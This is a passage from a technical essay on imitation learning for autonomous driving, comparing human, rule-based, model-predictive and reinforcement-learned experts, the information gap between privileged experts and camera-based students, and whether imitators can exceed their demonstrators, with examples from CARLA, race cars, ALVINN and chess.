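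Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, require an expert to do more than supply the actions to copy. If the car makes one wrong move and the expert then takes over, the extra cost must not grow with the length of the drive. The earlier bounds rest on the same assumption, since they give recovery a fixed cost, u. Under this definition, someone who drives a fast, clean lap but cannot save a sliding car would not count as an expert.

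### Four kinds of expert

A human driver needs no programming and uses eyes, mirrors, ears and the feel of the car. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) argue in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* that people are good drivers but poor coaches. DAgger requires the expert to label drives that the network controlled, which people find difficult, so in practice researchers record only the human driver's occasional takeovers.

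A rule-based planner computes its actions from the simulator's internal state. The most common one in recent CARLA research is PDM-Lite. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe how it works:

1. It searches the road map for a path along the route, and shifts the path sideways where an obstacle blocks the lane.
2. It predicts where every other road user will be over the next two seconds, assuming that they all keep their current controls.
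3. It picks a target speed with a standard car-following formula.
4. It simulates its own car at that speed. If the car would overlap with another road user, it sets the target speed to zero.
5. It converts the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Model-predictive control also plans ahead, but it searches for the best commands instead of following rules. At every step, the controller uses a model of the vehicle to find the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first command, and plans again. Pan and colleagues built such an expert for a one-fifth-scale race car. It planned two seconds ahead, 50 times per second. Its cost rose when the car left the middle of the track, missed its target speed, slid or needed large commands.

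The fourth kind learns from reward. Zhang and colleagues trained Roach, short for "RL coach", on a top-down image that CARLA draws from its exact state. The image shows the road, the route, the traffic lights and the recent positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Training took 10 million steps at ten per second, or about 280 hours of simulated driving. With a standard algorithm, the policy settled on standing still as the most rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that acts on the last ten seconds before a failure. It favors slowing down if the car crashed or ran a red light, and speeding up if the car got stuck.

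| Expert | Information | Main cost | States it can label | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Direct view of the road, sound, feel of the car | Hours of driving | States the person drives through, including takeovers | 94.8 on NAVSIM |
| PDM-Lite (rules) | Exact positions and speeds of all road users, lane map | Engineers' time | Any state in the simulator | 97 on Bench2Drive, 73 on Longest6 v2 |
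| Race car controller (model-predictive) | Position and motion from sensors worth over $6,000 | Sensors and constant replanning | Any state on the track | Every test run completed at 6 meters per second |
| Roach (reinforcement learning) | Top-down image of the exact scene | About a week on one machine | Any state in the simulator | 85 on 76 CARLA Leaderboard routes |

The last column mixes several tests, so it can't be used to rank the experts. Learned experts do not always drive better than rule-based ones. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) name two common sources of demonstrations for CARLA, the rule-based PDM-Lite and the reinforcement-learned Think2Drive. A student that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained on PDM-Lite completed 67 percent of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction, compared with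 33 percent for the best earlier student, which was trained on Think2Drive. Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to PDM-Lite's better driving.

An algorithmic expert can label any state, but the label may be bad. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) let a camera-based policy drive until it collided, then simulated what the expert PDM-Lite would have done in the moments before. Some of PDM-Lite's plans would still have ended in a crash, because it responds to danger mainly by braking along its planned path and does not check whether braking is enough. *RoG-DAgger* added paths that swerve to the side and kept only those that avoided the collision in simulation.

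### Learning by Cheating

CARLA's built-in autopilot can supply unlimited recordings, but a camera network that copies it directly has to learn to interpret the image and decide how to act on it at the same time. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) separated these two tasks.

In its first stage, "Learning by Cheating" trained a privileged agent by behavior cloning on about four hours of an autopilot's driving. The agent's input was a map of the surrounding 64 by 64 meters, showing the true positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Shifting or rotating this map gives an exact off-center view, without the distortions in ALVINN's altered images.

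In the second stage, a student with one front camera learned to predict the same path as the privileged agent. It trained first on the autopilot's recordings and then on its own driving, with the privileged agent labeling the states the student reached, as in DAgger. The privileged agent also provided a path for each of four commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight) in every frame, whereas the autopilot's recordings show only the maneuver it performed.

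Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately in a new town and new weather. A camera network trained directly on the autopilot completed 20 percent of its trips. Training a privileged agent on the autopilot first, then the camera network on that agent, gave 16 percent, so having two stages did not help by itself. Success rose to 64 percent when the agent also labeled the camera network's own driving, to 96 percent when it instead supplied paths for all four commands, and to 100 percent with both. The privileged agent was useful because the researchers could query it in any state and for any command.

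On a harder benchmark, NoCrash, a collision ends the trip as a failure. These are the success rates in a town that was not in the training data:

| Traffic | Weather | Student | Privileged agent | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Regular | Familiar | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Dense | Familiar | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| None | New | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Regular | New | 62% | 93% | 99% |
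| Dense | New | 39% | 45% | 59% |

The performance gap between the autopilot and the privileged agent comes from the first stage, which copied the autopilot's driving. The gap between the privileged agent and the student comes mostly from the second stage, which replaced the map with a camera. In familiar weather, the student did about as well as the privileged agent. In new weather, it lost 30 points even on empty roads, while the privileged agent's map looked the same in any weather. The autopilot failed about 40 percent of trips in dense traffic, so a perfect copy of it would have failed about as many.

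Since the map is so useful, an alternative is to train one network to draw it from the camera image and another to drive from it. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the two networks completed at most 65 percent of the trips, while their student completed all of them. The drawn maps were good on recorded images, but slightly unfamiliar views caused errors in the map that made the driving network fail.

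### Roach and its students

Roach was a better driver than the autopilot, mainly at traffic lights. The autopilot often waited so long at junctions that it missed the green light and drove through on red, about 1.9 times per kilometer in one test compared with 0.16 for Roach. That test used busy traffic in a new town and new weather. Zhang and colleagues also ran several camera-based students on it, all trained with DAgger:

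| Driver | Learned from | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Autopilot's actions | 31% | 43 |
| Student | Roach's actions | 57% | 66 |
| Student | Roach's action probabilities | 74% | 79 |
| Student | Roach's action probabilities and internal features | 87% | 88 |
| Autopilot | Hand-written rules | 91% | 79 |
| Roach | Reward | 95% | 96 |

Replacing the autopilot with a different expert raised the student's driving score by 23 points, and training the student to copy more of what the expert computes added another 22. The first gain may be specific to this test, because the student trained on the autopilot often stopped at reflections in puddles and stayed there.

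Action probabilities help because they contain more information than a single action. Suppose Roach's most likely steering command is zero both on a wide, empty road and in a narrow gap between parked cars. A student that copies only the action gets the same label in both places. The probabilities are spread out on the wide road and concentrated near zero in the gap, so a student trained on them also learns how precisely it has to steer.

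Copying Roach's internal features helped only if the student had the information to reproduce them. Roach's features include the planned route, because the route is drawn on its map. Students that received only an image and the car's speed did worse when they also had to match these features. They improved once they also received the navigation command.

The best student scored higher than the autopilot, but it had learned from Roach, and it remained eight points below Roach.

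### A race car that learned from better sensors

Pan and colleagues trained a real race car to imitate a model-predictive expert on an oval dirt track, about 30 meters long and 3 meters wide, whose surface changed from run to run. The expert used satellite positioning and inertial sensors. The student used one camera and wheel-speed sensors, which together cost less than $500, and set both steering and throttle 50 times per second.

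| Driver | Training frames | Average speed | Top speed | Share of one-minute run completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | none | 6.05 m/s | 8.14 m/s | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 5.51 m/s | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 8.01 m/s | 69% |
| DAgger | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 8.06 m/s | 100% |

The student trained with DAgger matched its expert after only four minutes of data. Its average speed was slightly higher, but the difference isn't meaningful because each figure comes from three runs. Behavior cloning with 3,000 frames finished every run only because it had learned to drive slowly. When trained on more data, it learned to drive at the expert's speed and crashed.

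The student could match the expert without satellite positioning because its own sensors provided most of the same information. On one short track, the camera image shows roughly where the car is, and the wheel sensors supply the speed, which a single image lacks. The expert therefore never acted on information the student couldn't work out, whereas a privileged expert in traffic often does.

### Driving well and being copyable

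Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a student learns when its expert has extra information. Let f(s) be the observation that the student receives in state s. If the student can represent any policy based on its observations, and training minimizes the log loss, then:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(s)\mid f(s)=o\big]$$

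The student's action probabilities are the average of the expert's over the states that look the same to the student. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

A student that learns the average of an expert's actions can do much worse than the best policy available to it. In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first is worth 1 point but needs a code that the agent has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two lose the agent 2 points each, and their order changes every time. The expert knows the order and always opens the door worth 2 points. The student can't see the order, so it learns to open one of the three at random, for an average of −2/3. It should use the first door, but the expert never demonstrates that.

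Suppose a parked van hides part of the sidewalk, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it in 5 percent of the recorded scenes. A privileged planner, which knows where the pedestrian is, brakes in those scenes and passes at full speed in the rest. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the student learns to brake 5 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is there. A careful person would slow down a little for every such van. The planner never does this, so the recordings contain no examples of it.

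*RAIL* (2026) reports that DAgger improves on behavior cloning by correcting covariate shift, but leaves the mismatch in information between teacher and student because it queries the same privileged teacher. *RAIL* instead trains teachers to be easier to imitate, and its students had the highest scores and the smallest gaps in every environment tested.

Zimmerlin and colleagues found that the expert PDM-Lite by default slowed early for pedestrians about to enter the road, even those still hidden by a parked vehicle. They adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four meters in front of a pedestrian who was by then in plain view, which gave the student a visible reason to brake. Students trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's own rate of hitting pedestrians did not change. Two experts with equally good safety records can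 therefore be very different teachers.

The researchers suspect a related cause for one remaining failure. At night, a pedestrian may be almost invisible until the headlights reach them. The expert would already have braked by then, so its recordings never show a car still moving fast with a pedestrian lit up ahead. The student reaches that state without having learned to brake in it.

### LEAD: an expert redesigned for its student

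Nguyen and colleagues modified the expert PDM-Lite to remove much of its advantage over the student. They named the new expert LEAD, for Learner-Expert Asymmetry in Driving, and described three gaps between expert and student.

The visibility gap arises when the expert acts on things the student cannot see. LEAD ignores road users that the student's cameras cannot show given the weather and time of day, and stops only for traffic lights within the cameras' view. Because the student receives no speed limit and sees signs only occasionally, LEAD also drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby vehicles.

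The uncertainty gap comes from the expert's exact measurements. PDM-Lite receives every vehicle's speed and acceleration, so it can safely pass through a gap that would be reckless for a driver who has to estimate them. LEAD brakes when a visible hazard is near, even if the exact measurements imply no collision. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are, which leaves more room.

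The intent gap arises because the expert follows a dense line of route points, while the student received a single target point that could be far ahead or in another lane. Nguyen and colleagues closed this gap by giving the student the earlier and additional target points discussed in connection with shortcuts.

To measure the effect of the first two changes, they collected equal amounts of data with LEAD and PDM-Lite on the same routes and trained the same network on each dataset. The student's driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 with PDM-Lite data to 34.1 with LEAD data, well beyond the variation between training runs. On Bench2Drive's short routes it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two experts have nearly the same driving scores on both benchmarks, so better driving by the expert does not explain the student's gain. LEAD completed 93 percent of the route on Longest6 v2, compared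 with 100 percent for PDM-Lite.

Zhong and colleagues limited PDM-Lite's view in a similar way when they used it to correct a student's driving. The student's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 45. They also gave the expert more ways to avoid a collision and changed when it took over, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the narrower view.

Nguyen and colleagues gave their final student 73 hours of demonstrations instead of 40, a larger network, and radar in addition to cameras and a laser scanner. It still performed worse than its expert, and the gap was by far the largest in Town13, a large CARLA map whose test routes average more than 12 kilometers.

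| Test | Student | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Bench2Drive, routes without an infraction | 86.8% | 96.6% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 62 | 73 |
| Town13, included in training, normalized score | 14.7 | 58.5 |
| Town13, left out of training, normalized score | 4.0 | 58.5 |

The normalized score adjusts the infraction penalty for the distance driven, which makes it fairer on long routes. The expert in the last two rows is PDM-Lite. In the unseen town, the student completed 40 percent of the route distance, compared with 83 percent for the expert. The student's score more than tripled when its training included the town, but it was still a quarter of the expert's, so unfamiliar streets explain only part of the gap.

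Some of the remaining gap between student and expert comes from information the student lacks. A smaller version of the student scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone and 52 when Nguyen and colleagues added either a laser scanner or radar. They attribute much of the rest to compounding errors, since their student never trained on its own driving.

### What a human driver knows

Nguyen and colleagues tested their changes only on a rule-based expert in simulation. They leave open whether the same principles apply to learned experts, human demonstrations or driving on real roads. Guan and colleagues also list the mismatch between learner and expert among the field's open problems.

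The gaps are probably different when the expert is a person. People cannot see through a parked van, so when they slow down near one, the reason is usually visible to a camera too. They also judge speeds imprecisely and keep a margin, much as LEAD does. But people also act on things a camera doesn't record. A driver may pull over for a siren, slow down because a school is about to let out, or wait because another driver waved. In CARLA, Zimmerlin and colleagues' student similarly failed to make way for emergency vehicles coming from behind, because it had no rear camera and its laser scanner could not distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle.

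Human and algorithmic experts can teach at different stages of training. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) began with two camera-based policies that had learned from human driving, let them drive in AlpaSim, and had a privileged teacher label the states they reached. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning in a separate simulator that draws no images, so its training took less compute. For each label, the system copied the student's situation into that simulator, let the teacher drive on from there, and used the teacher's path as the target.

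One policy's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and the other's from 3.9 to 37.1. Ordinary behavior cloning on human recordings from the same kind of scenes instead lowered the first score to 12.8 and raised the second to 25.2. The first policy also caused collisions in 23 percent of scenes, up from 10 percent. The teacher had exact maps and the positions of all vehicles, so its labels can have the same visibility and uncertainty gaps as PDM-Lite's.

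Limiting what a human driver sees can narrow the driver's advantage over the network. DAVE's driver wore video goggles that showed the view from one of the truck's cameras, and so had little visual information that the network lacked. Researchers could test how much the gap matters by having people drive the same routes twice, once with such goggles and once with a normal view, and training one network on each set of recordings.

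## Whether the expert sets an upper bound

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) states the usual view of imitation learning, that the demonstrator's performance typically sets an upper bound on the imitator's. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "ceiling" that depends on the quality of the demonstrations and remains even if the imitation is perfect. Such statements often mix three claims, only one of which is an upper bound.

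### Three claims about the expert

Let J(π\*) be the expert's average performance and J(π̂) the imitator's, with higher values better.

- **A perfect copy performs exactly as well as the expert.** If the imitator takes the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, J(π̂) = J(π\*). This is true by definition and leaves open how an imperfect copy performs.
- **A well-trained imitator does not fall far below the expert.** The error bounds for behavior cloning have this form: J(π\*) − J(π̂) is at most some amount Δ.
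- **No imitator performs better than the expert.** In symbols, J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*). This is the expert upper bound.

Suppose a driver completes 96 of 100 trips without a fault, and theory guarantees that the imitator completes at most two fewer. The imitator then completes at least 94, but it could also complete 99, because the guarantee only limits how far it falls short of the driver. Rajaraman and colleagues likewise limit the expert's value minus the learner's, which gives a lower bound on the learner's value but no upper bound.

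An imitator that stays close to the expert can't do much better or much worse than the expert. If the driver completes 96 of 100 trips and the imitator departs from what the driver would have done in only 2, the other 98 are identical, so the imitator completes between 94 and 98. Foster and colleagues used this reasoning to limit how much an imitator can lose. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result for any two policies, so it also limits how much an imitator can gain. The limit loosens as departures become more common. With continuous steering, an imitator departs slightly from the driver on every trip, so the limit no longer excludes anything.

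Brown and colleagues distinguish between two meanings of "better than the expert", which are beating the average demonstration and beating the best one. Tiredness and distraction lower a driver's average performance, so an imitator can beat that average and still drive worse than the driver does on their best trip.

### The argument for an upper bound

The case for the upper bound has three premises and a conclusion:

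1. The training loss is lowest when the policy matches the expert.
2. Training favors nothing except a lower loss.
3. Any departure from the expert's behavior makes the driving worse.
4. Therefore the imitator cannot perform better than the expert.

A network that minimizes the log loss matches the expert if it can represent the expert's policy and receives the information behind the expert's actions. *RAIL* states the second condition exactly by requiring that, given what the network observes, the expert's action does not depend on anything else the expert observes. With squared error, the network can fail to match the expert even when it has all the information, because the loss is lowest at the average of the expert's actions, which may be an action the expert never takes.

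Training minimizes only the loss on the training frames. In other situations, the network's behavior depends on its design, on how engineers balance and alter the data, and on how the system turns the network's output into an action. Engineers can also change the target. The 2020 PilotNet kept closer to the lane center than its drivers did, but it had learned from a center marked by labelers, so the labelers, rather than the drivers, were its experts in the relevant sense.

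The premise that every departure from the expert makes the driving worse is true only if the expert is perfect. No driver can beat a perfect expert, however it learned to drive, so imitation would not be the cause of the upper bound. Real experts have limits that an imitator may not share. For example, ALVINN used a rear camera to steer in reverse and could drive backward faster than a person relying on mirrors.

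So the argument shows only that training does not aim to surpass the expert, not that the imitator cannot. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also describe an advantage that imitators can have over experts that are algorithms. Such an expert may be too slow for large problems, while a network trained on its answers to small ones can handle much larger ones.

### A driver with a bias and a wobble

Suppose the correct curvature in some situation is c, and the driver steers

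$$a=c+\beta+e$$

where β is a constant bias and e is random noise that averages to zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the network's output is p, its average squared error against the recordings is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-a)^2\big]=(p-c-\beta)^2+\sigma^2$$

If the driver's steering is the correct steering c plus a bias β and zero-mean noise of variance σ², a network trained on squared error has the lowest expected loss when its prediction p equals c + β. A perfectly fitted network therefore keeps the driver's bias but not the noise, so its mean squared error against the correct steering is β², compared with β² + σ² for the driver. A real network also has fitting error, so it steers more accurately than the driver only if that error adds less than σ² to its mean squared error.

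In the earlier model of a car on a straight road, whose policy steers back toward the center, a constant steering bias β leaves the car 100β meters off center. Steering noise with standard deviation σ that is independent from one decision to the next moves the car around the center with a standard deviation of only about 16σ meters, because errors to the left and right largely cancel. A bias therefore typically puts the car about six times as far off center as noise of the same size. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the center for three drivers and for networks that copied them. The last column assumes that the network has a constant fitting error of 0.0005 per meter in the same direction as the driver's bias.

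| Driver's bias (per meter) | Driver's noise (per meter) | Driver | Perfectly fitted network | Network with fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 16.4 cm | 2 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.0002 | 0.003 | 5.3 cm | 2 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.0010 | 0.003 | 11.1 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm |

The network clearly beats the driver in the first row, where noise dominates. In the second row it beats the driver only if it fits the data well. In the third row most of the driver's error is bias, so even a perfect fit reduces the error by only one centimeter.

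Averaging out noise also takes data. If a driver's noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, the average of 36 independent examples is still off by about 0.0005. Consecutive frames are not independent, because a driver who drifts into a slight turn holds it for a moment. If each wobble lasts one second, collecting 36 independent examples takes 36 seconds of driving in similar situations.

Some design choices reintroduce the driver's noise. A policy that learns the full distribution of the driver's actions and samples from it will wobble about as much as the driver. A network that receives past frames can also copy part of the wobble, as in the copycat problem.

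The bias can depend on the situation, as when a driver cuts left-hand corners or brakes late behind trucks, and the network learns it along with everything else. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) objects that plain cloning, given imperfect human data, trains a robot to imitate the incorrect examples too. The demonstrations for *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) had a large, deliberate bias. The people who drove in the CARLA simulator tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a perfect copy of them would do the same.

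If the demonstrator's mistakes are spread roughly uniformly at random, Brown and colleagues expect cloning to match the demonstrator's average performance, or beat it slightly at best. Their experiments are consistent with this. They cloned partly trained reinforcement learning agents on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The clone beat the average demonstration in three of the nine tasks and did worse in six, but in all except one the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the clone's own scores.

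Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert that takes a random wrong action some fraction η of the time. The learner must match the expert as it would be without these errors, which is harder than beating the noisy expert. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the number of decisions. For an error rate of 1 percent and a one-minute drive of 1,200 decisions, that factor is about 170,000. This growth can occur, for example, when one wrong action takes the expert off the right route permanently. Only an error-free recording then shows what to do near the end, and only about one recording in 170,000 is error-free.

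If the learner can instead act for itself and ask the noisy expert what to do in the states it reaches, the number grows only polynomially with T. Lane following is far from the worst case, since a car that wobbles returns to the lane.

### ALVINN against a human driver

Pomerleau compared ALVINN's position on the road with that of a person driving the same van.

| Driver | Mean distance from road center | Standard deviation |
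|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | 1.6 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Person | 4.0 cm | 5.47 cm |

ALVINN's average position was closer to the center than the person's, but its position varied more. This looks like the toy case with the bias removed and the noise kept, whereas least-squares training should do the opposite. Combining the two columns gives a root-mean-square distance from the center of 7.4 centimeters for ALVINN and 6.8 for the person, so the person drove slightly better by this measure.

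The van had about 17.5 centimeters to spare on each side of the path Pomerleau used for many of his tests. If positions follow a normal distribution, a vehicle with ALVINN's figures would have a wheel over the edge of that path about 1.8 percent of the time, and one with the human driver's figures about 0.7 percent, so ALVINN's lower average offset did not make it the safer driver.

It is also unclear how repeatable the figures are. In Pomerleau's comparison of training methods, the best network had a standard deviation of 14.8 centimeters. That is twice the spread in the table, and the gap between the two tests is larger than the gap between ALVINN and the person. The comparison is good evidence that a network trained for a few minutes could drive about as accurately as a person on one road, but poor evidence that the network was better.

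It is also unclear whether the better centering came from the demonstrations. If the person usually drove 4 centimeters to one side of the center, the recordings paired that position with steering straight ahead. The altered images did not correct this, because their labels led back to the person's path rather than to the center of the road. A network that fit this training data exactly would also have driven 4 centimeters off center.

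The balanced stock of 200 patterns may also help explain why the network had less bias than the person, since centering was far worse when Pomerleau trained without it. But the rule that keeps the stock's average steering close to straight ahead only corrects an unequal number of left and right turns. It does not change which lane position goes with straight steering. The rule therefore better explains why the network had little bias of its own than why it had less than the person.

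Chance could easily explain the remaining 2.4 centimeters. With a look-ahead distance of 25 meters, a constant steering error of 0.00008 per meter would move the van that far. In Pomerleau's open-loop test, ALVINN's steering differed from a human driver's by an average of almost 40 times that error. To settle the question, a researcher could record several people who drive at different distances from the center, train networks on each person's data with and without the balancing rule, and check whether each network's offset follows its driver's.

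### When the average of two good actions is bad

Averaging smooths out a driver's wobble because the correct action lies in the middle of the recorded ones. But suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide lane, and a car must pass at least 1.2 meters to one side to miss it. Half the drivers pass 1.5 meters to its left and half pass 1.5 meters to its right. As at a fork, squared error is lowest for the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the box even though every demonstration was safe.

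Even if 70 percent of the drivers go left, the average path passes 0.6 meters left of center and still hits the box. The average path clears the box only if at least 90 percent of the drivers choose the same side.

Here the network reaches the lowest possible loss but drives far worse than every driver it learned from, which counts against the idea that perfect training at least reproduces the expert. When a driver wobbles slightly left and right of the correct curvature, the steering angles in between are also good, but when a box lies between two good paths, steering between them hits the box.

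One remedy is an output that can represent several good actions at once. ALVINN's output did this at a fork by forming two hills of activation, one for each branch, but the system chose between them again on every image. Codevilla and colleagues quote Pomerleau's observation that the result was often "an oscillation in the dictated travel direction". When the two hills are almost equally high, a small change in the image can reverse the choice.

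Diffusion models, which also generate images, are a newer way to represent several actions. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, describe a driving policy of this kind:

1. In training, the program adds a random amount of noise to the expert's action.
2. A network receives the camera features, the noisy action and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise that the program added.
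3. To drive, the policy starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time, until an action remains.

Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so in the same situation the policy may turn left one time and right another, without averaging the two. It can still switch between actions from one frame to the next, as ALVINN did.

Machado and Antonelo found that a plain diffusion policy could represent both turns at an intersection but drove inconsistently on harder routes. They added a second output, trained with ordinary squared error to predict the expert's action. It shares the diffusion part's image-processing layers, and they discard it after training. On Claw, a test with several correct answers for each input, the combined method had about 85 percent less error than squared-error cloning and 10 percent less than plain diffusion, so plain diffusion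 alone had removed about 83 percent of the error. On simulated drives through several intersections without a prescribed route, the combined policy covered the longest average distance. The squared-error loss thus helped the network learn useful features, even though the action it predicted would have been the wrong one to take.

### Telling the network which way to go

At an intersection, the choice between left and right usually depends on the destination, which is not in the image. Codevilla and colleagues wrote the driver's hidden intention as h, so that the expert's action is a function of both the observation and h. They then gave the network a command c that reveals the relevant part of the intention:

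$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i,c_i),\,a_i\big)$$

The four commands were follow the road, turn left, go straight and turn right. While recording, the driver indicated the command by pressing a button on the steering wheel before each intersection. A route planner supplied the commands when the network drove.

"End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning" compares two designs. One fed the command into the network together with the image and the car's speed. The other used the command to switch between output branches, one for each command, so the network could not ignore it. All the branches shared the layers that processed the image, and every training batch contained an equal number of examples for each command.

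The networks learned from two hours of human driving in one simulated town, including about 12 minutes in which the driver had to correct disturbances to the steering. Each network then attempted 50 trips of at least one kilometer in each of two towns. The table gives the share of trips in which the car reached its destination in time and the distance between infractions (collisions or lane departures).

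| Network | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Direction to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

Without commands, the network drove the farthest between infractions in the training town because it could take the easiest way through each intersection, but it seldom reached its destination. Giving it an arrow pointing to the destination did not help much, since it eventually left the road to take a shortcut. On a physical one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area with 14 intersections, the network with branches missed no turns and needed 0.67 interventions per run, while the network that took the command as an ordinary input missed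 11 percent of turns and needed 2.33 interventions.

Navigation commands resolve only the choices a route planner can make. A route planner doesn't specify which side of a box to pass on, so the driving model still needs an output with several peaks, or demonstrators who all follow the same rule.

How often this matters depends on the data. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) found few situations with several distinct expert actions in standard datasets of simulated robot tasks, and ordinary regression remained competitive. Single-lane driving should have even fewer such situations.

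Both remedies prevent the network from driving worse than its demonstrators at an ambiguous point, but neither trains it to drive better than they do.

### Chess models that outplay their training games

The clearest case of cloning that exceeds its data comes from chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games. Each network learned only from games between players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received no rules, ratings, rewards or picture of the board. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

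The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 percent against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on how the network chose its moves. A prediction network assigns a probability to every move, and a setting called temperature, τ, determines how strongly it favors the most likely ones. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and 20 percent make each of three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the network copies these proportions and plays the best move 40 percent of the time. That rises to 57 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and to almost 100 percent as the temperature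 approaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that has learned the data perfectly never beats its best expert when it samples at a temperature of 1. Its choices are then an average of the experts' choices, so its expected reward is an average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest one. The expert upper bound therefore holds for a network that exactly copies a mixture of experts in situations that all of them share. It no longer holds if the network always chooses the most likely move, because the network is then taking something like a majority vote instead of copying the mixture.

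The vote can also go wrong. If 60 percent of players make the same blunder and 40 percent find the best move, the network at a low temperature blunders every time and plays worse than the average player. Noise and bias have the same roles here as in the steering example. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a single expert usually chooses correctly and otherwise moves at random, a network imitating that expert always beats the expert at a low enough temperature.

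Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which the weakest network played Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but it rose much more in a few positions. This fits players who mostly move sensibly and then blunder at an important moment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because its data was less varied, as stronger players' choices in common positions were more alike. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes more random mistakes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes, because the stronger player has ideas that the weaker one lacks. The researchers say their result shows that the network removed errors, but gives no evidence that it found new solutions that a human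 expert could not devise.

Their proofs assume that all the experts face the same situations, but a driver's habits help determine which situations that driver records. Suppose many drivers each steer back toward a preferred position in the lane. The preferred positions vary around the center with a standard deviation of 30 centimeters, and each driver wanders around the preferred position with a standard deviation of 16 centimeters. The total standard deviation is then 34 centimeters, the same as for PilotNet's drivers.

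Pooling data from drivers who prefer different lane positions removes their average bias but also weakens the network's ability to correct its own errors. A frame recorded 30 centimeters to the right of center usually comes from a driver who likes to be there and is steering straight. Averaged over all the drivers found in that position, the steering back toward the center is only 22 percent as strong as that of a driver who prefers the center. With a constant steering error of 0.001 per meter, the network in the earlier lane model would settle 45 centimeters off center instead of 10.

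### Ranked demonstrations

Other imitators exceed their demonstrators by learning what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a higher total reward to the better demonstration in each pair, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes this reward. On two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops, the resulting policies did significantly better than the demonstrations in every test.

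Ranking the demonstrations shows the direction of improvement, which a set of equally trusted recordings does not. If the higher-ranked runs are consistently faster, the learned reward increases with speed, and a policy trained on it can drive faster than any of the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues removed the need for a person to rank the runs. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Behavior cloning produces a policy from unranked demonstrations.
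2. The researchers run this policy with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. They rank the runs by the amount of noise, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance.
4. T-REX learns a reward from the ranked runs, and reinforcement learning optimizes it.

Three of the nine tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Behavior cloning | D-REX |
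|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |

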